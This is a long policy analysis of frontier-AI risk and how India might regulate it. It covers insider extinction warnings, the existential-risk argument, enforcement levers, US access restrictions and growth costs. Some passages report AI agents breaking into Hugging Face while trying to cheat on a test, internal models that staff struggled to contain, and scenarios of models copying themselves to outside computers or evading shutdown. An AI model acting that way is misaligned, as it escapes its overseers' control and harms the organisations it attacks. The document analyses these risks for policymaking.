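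### The September warnings about extinction

The researcher Sitharaman cited was Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, three days before her speech, and announced it in posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people developing the technology sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

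Coxon thought many OpenAI employees had not taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and he suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. He complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call this work fake.

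Coxon's posts made two claims that need different evidence. One is that the people building AI are afraid of it, and his colleagues confirmed this within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

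The other claim, that AI could kill everyone, does not follow from how many people at the companies believe it. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and his ten-year timeframe extends well past Coxon's "end of the decade". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Hubinger also called the risk from current models low. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a blog post that broadly sympathises with Coxon, he had joined Anthropic only that July and did not work on safety.

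He doesn't seem to have done it for money. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Some critics noticed that the Journal's interview appeared 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests that he planned the publicity, but he could have done that and still sincerely believed what he said.

Coxon's warning was one of many. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for tools to slow automated AI development. After Coxon resigned, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected warnings from nine AI experts, including staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and for governments to prioritize international coordination. OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls.

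Amodei published his essay on 12 September, the day after Sitharaman asked who in the industry would reassure the public. He offered little reassurance, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to build its successors, and that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies also supported a slowdown. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about the remedy, because he ruled out halting training.

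President Trump rejected the warnings three times within a week. He first said his priority was to stay ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He then said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). Finally, he called the fear of extinction a hoax and said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

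His point about China is a reason to think that slowing down would have disadvantages, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the European Union took the opposite position that week and called for global rules.

### Staff doubts in November

Concern inside the companies had become more specific by 24 November, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

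This is more useful than a probability of extinction because it concerns existing systems and tests that staff have run. It is still weak evidence for a legislator, because the article gives no figure for "many" employees, and a model that is hard to contain might have tried to copy itself elsewhere or might only have ignored an instruction to stop browsing.

The companies' replies did not dispel the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. The risk from internal models is another reason for an Indian law to cover models before their release.

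### The argument for existential risk

The usual argument has four steps:

1. AI systems become better than people at most of the work that brings power, including hacking, persuasion and AI research.
2. Developers build at least one such system without reliably giving it the goals they intended.
3. That system tries to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal.
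4. People fail to stop it, and it kills them or permanently takes control.

The first step looks much more likely than it did two years ago. Coxon expected systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). AI can't do either yet, but METR estimates that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every few months, so it is hard to be confident that it never will.

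The second step has the best support from people working in the field. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Competition makes the problem worse because a company that waits for a reliable method expects a less careful rival to overtake it.

The evidence for the third step is suggestive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access nobody had given them, and Amodei says they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They were trying to cheat on a test and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. If the argument is right, this is roughly what should happen, because breaking into other people's computers can help a system achieve an ordinary goal.

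There is no direct evidence for the fourth step, and there probably can't be any in advance, so people have to reason about how a contest with a more capable opponent would go.

Someone can hold an estimate like Hubinger's without thinking that doom is likely. If each of the four steps had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 13%. If each had a 30% chance, it would be 0.8%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 16.

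### Sceptical replies

One reply is that nobody has clearly defined the danger. Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) starts from a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Exposure is what people could lose, which here is every human life. But the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers everything from a spam filter to a superintelligence. Benthall argues that mundane harms are much more likely.

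He is right that a legislator needs a more precise description of the hazard. A law can't forbid "AI that causes extinction", but it can require a company to test whether its agents copy themselves onto other computers. Amodei's botnet scenario is specific enough to test for. Vagueness is a fair criticism of the public debate but a weaker one of the risk itself, because people can be in danger from something they can't yet describe exactly.

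Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and blames the atmosphere inside the companies. The criticism is insulting but partly reasonable, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked in the same company, read the same papers and presumably talked to each other. Their agreement therefore counts for much less than agreement among three strangers. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take a job in AI safety.

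Benthall adds that the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped for a valuation close to $2 trillion. A warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful the product is. But this motive can't explain Coxon, who gave up his shares, and someone trying to attract investors would be unlikely to say "we have no plan."

A third reply is that risk forecasts are unreliable. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. It adds that the historical rate of human extinction is zero. This point is weak, because nobody could have observed any other rate and because humans have never shared the planet with something more capable than themselves.

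The claim about experts has some support. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues had 169 people debate such risks for months in 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

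In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too sceptical, and the superforecasters were more so. This is a reason to take their low estimate of extinction risk less seriously, though someone can misjudge how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

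Researchers outside the safety teams are also worried. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control. Only about 17% of those invited took part. The second figure also shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind.

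*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the most substantial sceptical case, disputing the last step on the grounds that capability is different from power. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new technology slowly, can limit what it can access, and learn from each failure before the next. If so, people will have many opportunities to correct a badly aligned system. This argument is quite persuasive for AI that people choose to install, but less so for agents that break in, since Hugging Face never adopted the ones that attacked it.

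None of these replies brings the probability close to zero, and the argument for the risk doesn't establish Hubinger's 10% either. A legislator could reasonably put the probability anywhere from a fraction of 1% to more than 10%. Even the bottom of that range is far higher than the risk engineers accept from a dam or a nuclear reactor.

### What each kind of evidence can justify in law

Fraud losses are measured, but the damage AI will do through cyberattacks and election interference is inferred from experiments and incidents, mostly outside India. Estimates of the risk of extinction rest on expert judgement.

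| Risk | Best evidence | What nobody knows | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Complaints worth about ₹198 billion in 2025 | AI's share | More investigators; duties on banks and telecoms companies whatever tool the fraudster uses |
| Cyberattacks | Demonstrated attacks by AI systems | How many Indian attacks involve AI | Tests of powerful models for hacking ability; compulsory incident reports |
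| Election manipulation | Controlled experiments on opinions and donations | The effect on votes in India | Disclosure of who is behind a political chatbot; data for researchers |
| Extinction | Arguments, surveys and estimates by insiders | The probability, even roughly | Safety tests before and during training; inspections; emergency powers |

India's Supreme Court has considered how much evidence a restriction on new technology needs. In March 2020 it struck down a 2018 RBI order that told banks to stop serving cryptocurrency exchanges. The court accepted that the RBI could act before any harm occurred, but held that the ban was disproportionate because the RBI had not shown that the exchanges had damaged any of the banks it regulated. Courts usually give Parliament more latitude than a regulator. Still, a ministry that banned a class of AI models because of an insider's estimate could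 expect a similar challenge, while a duty to test them would be much easier to defend.

The court has been more willing to accept uncertainty in environmental cases. In a 1996 case about pollution from tanneries, it made the precautionary principle part of Indian law. Under this principle, where damage could be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing it, and a developer has to show that the project is harmless. Human extinction would be irreversible, but the principle belongs to environmental law, and a judge might not extend it to AI unless an Act said so.

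The cheapest way to improve policy on fraud would be to collect better data. The complaints portal could ask victims whether they suspected a cloned voice or face, and investigators could record what they found on seized computers. After a year or two, the government would have a rough idea of AI's share of fraud. Costly duties on the makers of voice-cloning tools would be hard to justify on the grounds of fraud alone if that share were 2%, but overdue if it were 40%.

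Regulation needs the most restraint in elections, because whoever is in power could use a law against persuasive messages against the opposition. The experiments support telling voters that they are talking to a machine and who is paying for it, but not letting officials decide which arguments are too effective.

A law can address existential risk by making its strictest duties depend on test results, so Parliament would not have to decide whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. It could require developers of the most powerful models to test whether those models have a few specific abilities, such as copying themselves to outside computers or evading a shutdown. If a model showed any of these abilities, its developer would have to suspend work on it until an independent team confirmed that it was contained. If the sceptics are right, the models will keep passing and developers will lose little more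 than the cost of the tests.

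## Whether Indian rules can reach models built abroad

A legal duty to test powerful models is useful only if India can make their developers obey it. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, where Indian inspectors have no right to enter data centres.

One view is that India can therefore govern only the use of AI within its borders. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best argument for this view. The agents responsible were still in testing, so no condition of sale could have stopped them. A model that attacks Indian banks from a foreign server does the same damage whether or not its developer has Indian customers. MeitY seems more comfortable governing use. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes ministry sources who wanted sector regulators to go ahead with their own AI rules, because "if MeitY gets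 tight, it affects everyone".

The opposing view is that a market as large as India's can set conditions of entry. The think tank NatStrat argued in *India's AI Gambit* that India can "legitimately demand responsible behaviour" from AI companies because it supplies them with so many customers and so much talent and data. OpenAI has called India its second-largest market by users. India could also influence what happens before release by refusing to let a company sell a model until it hands over its safety plan and test results. California and the EU already require the largest developers to disclose much of this, so giving New Delhi a copy would take them very little extra work.

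The second view is right about requests that cost companies little to meet, but much less convincing about expensive ones. Many Indian users pay nothing, and in November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan. If such a company left India, it would lose future growth more than present income. India also has to consider how the US government would react. In April 2025, during trade talks with the United States, India abolished its 6% tax on foreign companies' online advertising revenue.

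### How India has dealt with foreign companies

**Extraterritorial clauses** apply Indian law to conduct abroad. The data protection Act covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India, but nobody knows how well this will work because the main duties start only in May 2027. After two penalties, the Data Protection Board can advise the government to block a company's service, which gives the Act a remedy against companies that ignore its fines.

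India has a longer record of enforcing competition law against foreign companies. In October 2022 the Competition Commission fined Google ₹13.4 billion over its contracts with makers of Android phones and ordered it to change them. In January 2023 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order, and within a week Google announced that phone makers in India could license its apps separately. But Google had offices, revenue and business partners in India, while a Chinese laboratory that only publishes its models online may have none of these.

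The IT Rules of 2021 require social media platforms with more than five million Indian users to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution, which gives the government someone to hold responsible. Twitter missed the May 2021 deadline. In July the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost its immunity from liability for users' posts, and by August Twitter had made the required appointments.

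New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, presents the rules as a way to make social media platforms accountable. The rules don't clearly apply to a company that offers only a chatbot, because the definition of a social media platform requires users to interact with each other. In January 2026, MeitY did get X to block about 3,500 posts and delete more than 600 accounts after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of women. But unlike Anthropic, X runs a social network as well as distributing AI, so it risked losing its legal immunity.

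Blocking a service is the government's harshest tool. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps under section 69A of the IT Act. TikTok had roughly 200 million Indian users and has not returned. The September 2020 ban on the video game PUBG Mobile is more relevant to AI, because it changed a company's behaviour. The game's South Korean owner took the Indian publishing rights away from the Chinese company Tencent and released a separate Indian version.

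The government would find it much harder to block a leading American model. Indian programmers and companies use these models every day, and the outsourcing company TCS is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees. A block would hurt India so much that threatening one is not very credible, except against a product that has already caused serious harm.

**Public procurement** lets the government set terms as a customer. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek on office computers, and it didn't need a statute to do so. The government could also buy only models that come with independent test results. This would work well on a company that wants government contracts, but less well for the most capable cybersecurity models, where India has been the one asking for access.

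India has gone further with CCTV cameras. Since April 2025, manufacturers have had to submit internet-connected cameras and their source code to approved laboratories before selling them to anyone in India. The rule shows that the government is willing to make foreign companies pass a test before sale. But hundreds of applications were soon waiting, which shows the danger of requiring tests without enough testers.

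**Sector licences** give regulators strong control over foreign companies that need one themselves. Starlink, the American satellite internet service, began taking Indian orders in 2021 without a licence, and the government made it stop and refund its customers. It received a licence in June 2025 after accepting security conditions, including storing data in India. A foreign company that sells software for diagnosing disease also needs an import licence, which it gets through an agent in India. But a developer that sells a general-purpose model to a bank needs no licence from the RBI, which can act only through the bank.

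Data localisation rules require companies to keep data in India. In April 2018, the RBI gave payment companies six months to store their Indian payment data only in India. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because they had not complied. All three eventually satisfied the RBI, which lifted the last of the bans in August 2022. The RBI succeeded partly because it punished the companies without cutting off existing cardholders. A regulator could penalise an AI developer in the same way, by blocking new subscriptions while letting hospitals and offices that already depend on the model keep using it.

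| Lever | Does it bind a foreign developer? | Does it bind an Indian deployer? | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraterritorial clause | Yes, if it has money, staff or partners in India | Ordinary Indian law already does | Hard to collect a fine from a company with no presence |
| Local officer | Only if a new law extends the duty to AI developers | Only large social media platforms | An officer in Delhi may know little about training |
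| Blocking | Yes, if it values the Indian market | No, but it loses the service | Hurts users; virtual private networks get around it |
| Public procurement | Only if it wants the contract | Yes, if it supplies the government | No effect on private sales |
| Sector licence | Only if its own product needs one | Yes, in licensed industries | Misses general-purpose models |
| Data localisation | Yes, if it handles the data covered | Yes | Controls where data sits, not how a model behaves |

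None of these levers applies to a model that a foreign company keeps for internal use. For models on sale, an Indian Act could combine several of them. It could require the largest developers to appoint a local representative, file their test results and report serious incidents, and bar those that refuse from taking new customers. India could probably enforce this against OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but it would be much less likely to make any of them delay a training run.

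### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. India cannot withdraw such a model after release, and the developer may have no Indian revenue to lose.

India benefits from running foreign models on its own servers. In January 2025, Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers so that users' data would not go to China. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a copy that runs in an Indian data centre. But if the model helps someone write a computer virus, India has no practical way to hold the foreign developer accountable.

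Indian law could still bind people and companies in India that host, modify or sell such models. A cloud company that offers a downloaded model to thousands of customers could be required to test it first and keep logs. The case for regulating a start-up that removes a model's safeguards and sells the result is even clearer. These rules would not stop a competent criminal with a few graphics processors. For the most dangerous abilities, the only effective safeguards are those applied before the files are published, so in practice India would have to persuade the developer or its government to apply them.

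### India's AI Safety Institute

If foreign companies did send India their test results, someone would have to judge them. Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It uses a "hub and spoke" design rather than a large central laboratory, with the IndiaAI Mission coordinating work by universities, companies and government bodies.

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* reports that the Mission chose eight projects in its first call for proposals. They covered making models forget data, generating synthetic data, reducing bias, explaining decisions, protecting privacy, certifying ethical standards, auditing algorithms and testing governance. The second call's themes included watermarking, risk assessment and tools for stress testing. Most of this work would help a bank check a loan model, but very little would help the government find out whether a frontier model can copy itself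 to another computer.

The government does not appear to have published the institute's staff numbers, a separate budget or results from testing any frontier model. The ₹205 million allocated to safe and trusted AI over five years has to pay for the institute and much else. That averages ₹41 million a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute spends well over a hundred times as much. The parent programme has also received less than planned. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila, shows that the government cut the Mission's budget for 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and allotted ₹10 billion for the following year. Including the ₹192 million spent in 2024–25, the total for the three years is about ₹18 billion, less than a fifth of the five-year total.

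*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an October opinion article in Hindustan Times, warned that if India waits, other countries will define what AI safety means for the developing world. Its headline implies that the existing institute is not doing the job.

No developer seems to have announced an agreement to show India's institute its models before release, and more money might not secure one. Britain's institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. By September, it was reportedly not going to receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If the best-known institute of its kind can lose early access, India should not count on getting it through goodwill. India's institute could start with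 open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

Krishnan said in July that the United States was "regulating access to certain frontier models". A US order the month before had affected Indian users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order, which arrived on 12 June and barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

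The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government acted because Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order did little to stop attackers.

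The US government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted its restrictions on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

India wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its systems before attackers did. Fable was a poor substitute because Anthropic had designed it to refuse many harmless security requests, and the fix that satisfied the US government made it refuse more. Attackers can use any capable model that doesn't need US approval, so export controls can leave Indian defenders with worse tools than the attackers have.

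It isn't entirely clear who in India had Mythos, or when. On 6 June, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that government agencies and private firms had obtained it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. A month later, Krishnan was still negotiating for access. Some agencies may have had an earlier version, or the June report may have been premature.

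Without waiting for access to Mythos, CERT-In set up a "war room" in which officials used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that these models had an estimated 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) had reported Krishnan as saying that existing models could do 60% to 70% of the testing. These are different claims, but neither is very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one flaw and the weaker models probably miss the hard ones.

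CERT-In had access by early November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Ministry sources said it would begin slowly so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", Free Press Journal reported. That caution is sensible, because a tool that finds weaknesses in a government network produces a list that an enemy could steal and use. But CERT-In is using the model to test Indian software, which does not test whether the model itself is safe.

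India relies on an American assurance that it will not be cut off again. Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*). This does not cover models India has not yet received. Krishnan added that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. In ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg described a gradual release to trusted partners. India could therefore keep access to the models it already has but get each new one months after the United States.

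Storing data in India would not have helped in June, because customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access. The government responded by planning more domestically controlled infrastructure, as Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. But an Indian data centre protects users only if it runs a model that nobody abroad can withdraw. CERT-In should keep its war room and its substitute models even now that it has Mythos, and hospitals and banks need a second model they can switch to.

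This dependence also weakens India's position as a regulator, because a government that is asking Washington for access to the next Mythos will hesitate to threaten the company that makes it.

### Vaishnaw's call for shared principles

India would need less power over foreign developers if those developers' own governments tested models properly and shared the results. On 23 October, Vaishnaw urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to establish shared principles for evaluating AI, EconoTimes reported. A Stanford University ranking from late 2025 put India third, far behind the United States and China, so he may well have meant to include India.

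The report of his remarks does not name a forum, and the existing ones all have drawbacks:

- The United Nations includes everyone. India took part in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called it "a deciding forum", according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). In fact, the dialogue cannot bind any government.
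- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. India signed the declaration there and joined the ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. China signed at Bletchley too, but the summits meet only about once a year and rely on voluntary promises.
- The international network of AI safety institutes has the right expertise. Its founding members in 2024 included neither India nor China.
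- Pax Silica excludes China. In November, India and nine other countries signed a declaration on critical minerals, chip design and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These are matters of supply, not of testing.

World leaders discussed stronger oversight of frontier models at the UN in September. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, wanted a larger role for developing countries (Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026)). He also defended each country's right to build its own models according to its national priorities (Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026)). A club of three or four countries is hard to reconcile with a larger role for developing countries. Shared principles are compatible with each country's right to build its own models, as long as they cover how to test a model and leave each country to decide what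 to build.

An agreement on testing may be more realistic than one on limits. President Trump rejected guardrails in September, but US Commerce Department researchers tested Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic has promised American officials earlier access to future models. If the US and China used the same published test for, say, whether a model can copy itself to outside computers, India could use the results without repeating all the work. India would still need a few people who can spot a bad test, and its institute could train them by having them run the same tests on Chinese and American models that anyone can download.

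## Whether a law would cost India growth

Even a law that India could enforce might do more harm than good if it slowed the spread of useful AI. Government economists considered both sides of the problem in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the 2025–26 Economic Survey.

They argued that the fixed costs of compliance are hardest on small firms. A large foreign developer can spread the cost of an audit over millions of customers, but a start-up with eight employees may have to pay for one instead of hiring another person. Rules that companies in rich countries can afford to follow might therefore stifle India's smaller and poorer ones.

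But they also argued that having few or no clear rules can undermine trust and slow adoption, particularly in health care, education, government and finance. A hospital may decide not to buy a diagnostic model if it doesn't know who pays when the model misses a tumour.

Both claims can be true of the same law, since its liability rules might reassure the hospital while its paperwork hurts the start-up. To address this, the Survey proposed limiting heavier duties, such as impact assessments and monitoring, to larger companies and riskier uses.

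Advice from international lenders supports both sides. The World Bank recommended a clear regulatory framework for South Asia to reduce uncertainty, according to Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). In *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity* (2026), the IMF urged India to simplify compliance so that firms can grow, though this advice was about business regulation in general.

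### Why calls to slow AI look different from India

International calls to slow AI are growing, but India's situation is different, according to CNA's article of 1 October. India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so the analysts in the article saw wider adoption and managing its consequences as the more immediate concern.

Others take a similar view. Amitabh Kant, former head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, believes India can become an AI power without building the biggest models (Open Magazine, *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*). Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, expects the country to become a global example of large-scale adoption (Webindia123, *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption*, 2026). Vincent Belinga, a World Bank economist, wants India to spread existing applications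 widely and invest in frontier models only where it has an advantage.

Mithun MK disagreed in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). He doubted predictions of human extinction, but thought governments should not wait for the worst case when AI systems were already breaking into real organisations. He wanted India to support a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies, and governments would agree on which capabilities should trigger more tests or a halt. He also said a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to protect their lead.

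These positions conflict less than they seem to. An international pause would stop companies from training more powerful models, but most of the gains Belinga describes come from tools that already exist, such as translation services and software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Clinics could keep adopting these tools during a pause. India would miss out on newer models that would be better and perhaps cheaper, but it would keep much of the benefit. The need for adoption is therefore a weak argument against slowing the development of frontier models, though it is a good argument against rules that delay the use of existing tools.

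### How much growth is at stake

The World Bank estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to India's labour productivity growth over the next decade, according to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). After ten years, output per worker would be about 1% to 8% higher. The gain depends on how quickly India deploys AI and what else it invests in. The Bank thinks AI could complement the work of 14% of Indian workers.

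Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, is more optimistic. In Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026), he said AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual GDP growth. His team looks at the tasks within each job, and expects AI to help with many of a programmer's tasks but few of a farm worker's. That estimate assumes AI will make people more productive without replacing them, and Orlik acknowledged that nobody knows whether that will happen. He expected the gains to take three to five years because companies must first build AI into their systems.

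The IMF's simulations show much smaller gains. They suggest that AI could raise total factor productivity in emerging Asia, including India, by 0.3 to 3 percentage points over a decade, or roughly 0.03 to 0.3 a year. Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it leaves out growth from any extra investment that AI attracts. That may explain part of the gap, but Orlik's figure is 30 times the IMF's lowest.

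Some of the analysis comes from the consultancies McKinsey and EY, which sell advice on adopting AI and so gain from enthusiasm about it. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), the government's main statement of the growth case, credits McKinsey with analysis. EY's *The Aidea of India* (2026) cites unnamed analysts for the claim that India's plans for domestic AI could add up to $1 trillion to the economy by 2035. The World Bank has less at stake, although it also invests in AI tools for farming.

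### Who uses AI now

Estimates of how many Indian firms use AI range from under a quarter to almost nine in ten:

| Share using AI | Which firms | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4% | Firms in a World Bank survey | Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* |
| Nearly 60% | "Indian firms", according to the IMF | ETV Bharat |
| 59% | Large enterprises | Menon (2026), in *The AI Scale Trap Facing Indian CIOs and CTOs* |
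| 87% | "Enterprises", according to Nasscom | A government document from PIB |

The IMF's figure is so close to the one for large enterprises that it may describe them instead. Nasscom represents the companies that sell the software. The World Bank's figure is probably the best guide to AI use by ordinary businesses, but even it may overstate that use, because only 3.5% of the firms paid for AI. In the United States, 42.7% of firms used AI and 23.1% paid for it.

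Regulation isn't among the main obstacles these surveys report. Employers told the IMF about skill shortages, inadequate tools and trouble integrating AI with their systems. Firms in the World Bank's survey wanted better infrastructure and education. The think tank The Dialogue surveyed 308 people and organisations and found that talent and unstandardised data were the main constraints, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026).

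This is weaker evidence for a law than it looks, because India has no dedicated AI law for firms to complain about. But it suggests that a promise not to regulate would do little to increase adoption. In EY's survey, 64.5% of respondents called problems with data governance and security very severe, and clear security rules might help some of them.

### What rules have cost elsewhere

The best-known forecasts of what an AI law costs come from Europe. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission was proposing the law, so it had a reason to make the cost look small.

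The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It reached these figures partly by applying the extra cost to all AI spending, although the Act's strictest duties cover only high-risk uses. Neither forecast can be checked against results yet, because most of those duties start in December 2027.

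The EU's general data protection law, in force since 2018, has a longer record, and some of it is discouraging. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues studied millions of Android apps and concluded in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of the apps from the market and halved the number of new ones. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to the United States soon after the law took effect.

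These studies measure the law's economic harm but not its privacy benefits, and some of the lost apps may have deserved to disappear. But the data protection law applies to almost every business that handles personal data, so the findings are a reason for caution about an equally broad AI law. They are much weaker evidence about one that covers a few hundred lenders or ten frontier developers.

India could soon gather its own evidence. The main duties under its data protection Act begin in May 2027, and the government could survey small firms before and after that date to measure what compliance costs them.

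### Jobs

Krishnan said that people who work with their minds are at the greatest risk of being replaced by AI (Outlook Business' *AI poses highest risk to white-collar jobs, focus must be on upskilling*). He also said that India faces less job disruption than Western countries because white-collar workers make up a smaller share of its workforce (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Faces Lower Risk of AI Job Disruption Than the West*).

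The World Bank's evidence supports both sides. The Bank estimates that AI could automate fewer than one in ten jobs in developing economies, compared with more than a third in rich ones, according to IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026). But the jobs at risk include the call-centre and entry-level technology work that has brought many Indian graduates into the middle class. A World Bank (2026) presentation reports that when South Asian outsourcing firms adopted AI rapidly, exports surged while younger workers with upper-middle skill levels lost jobs.

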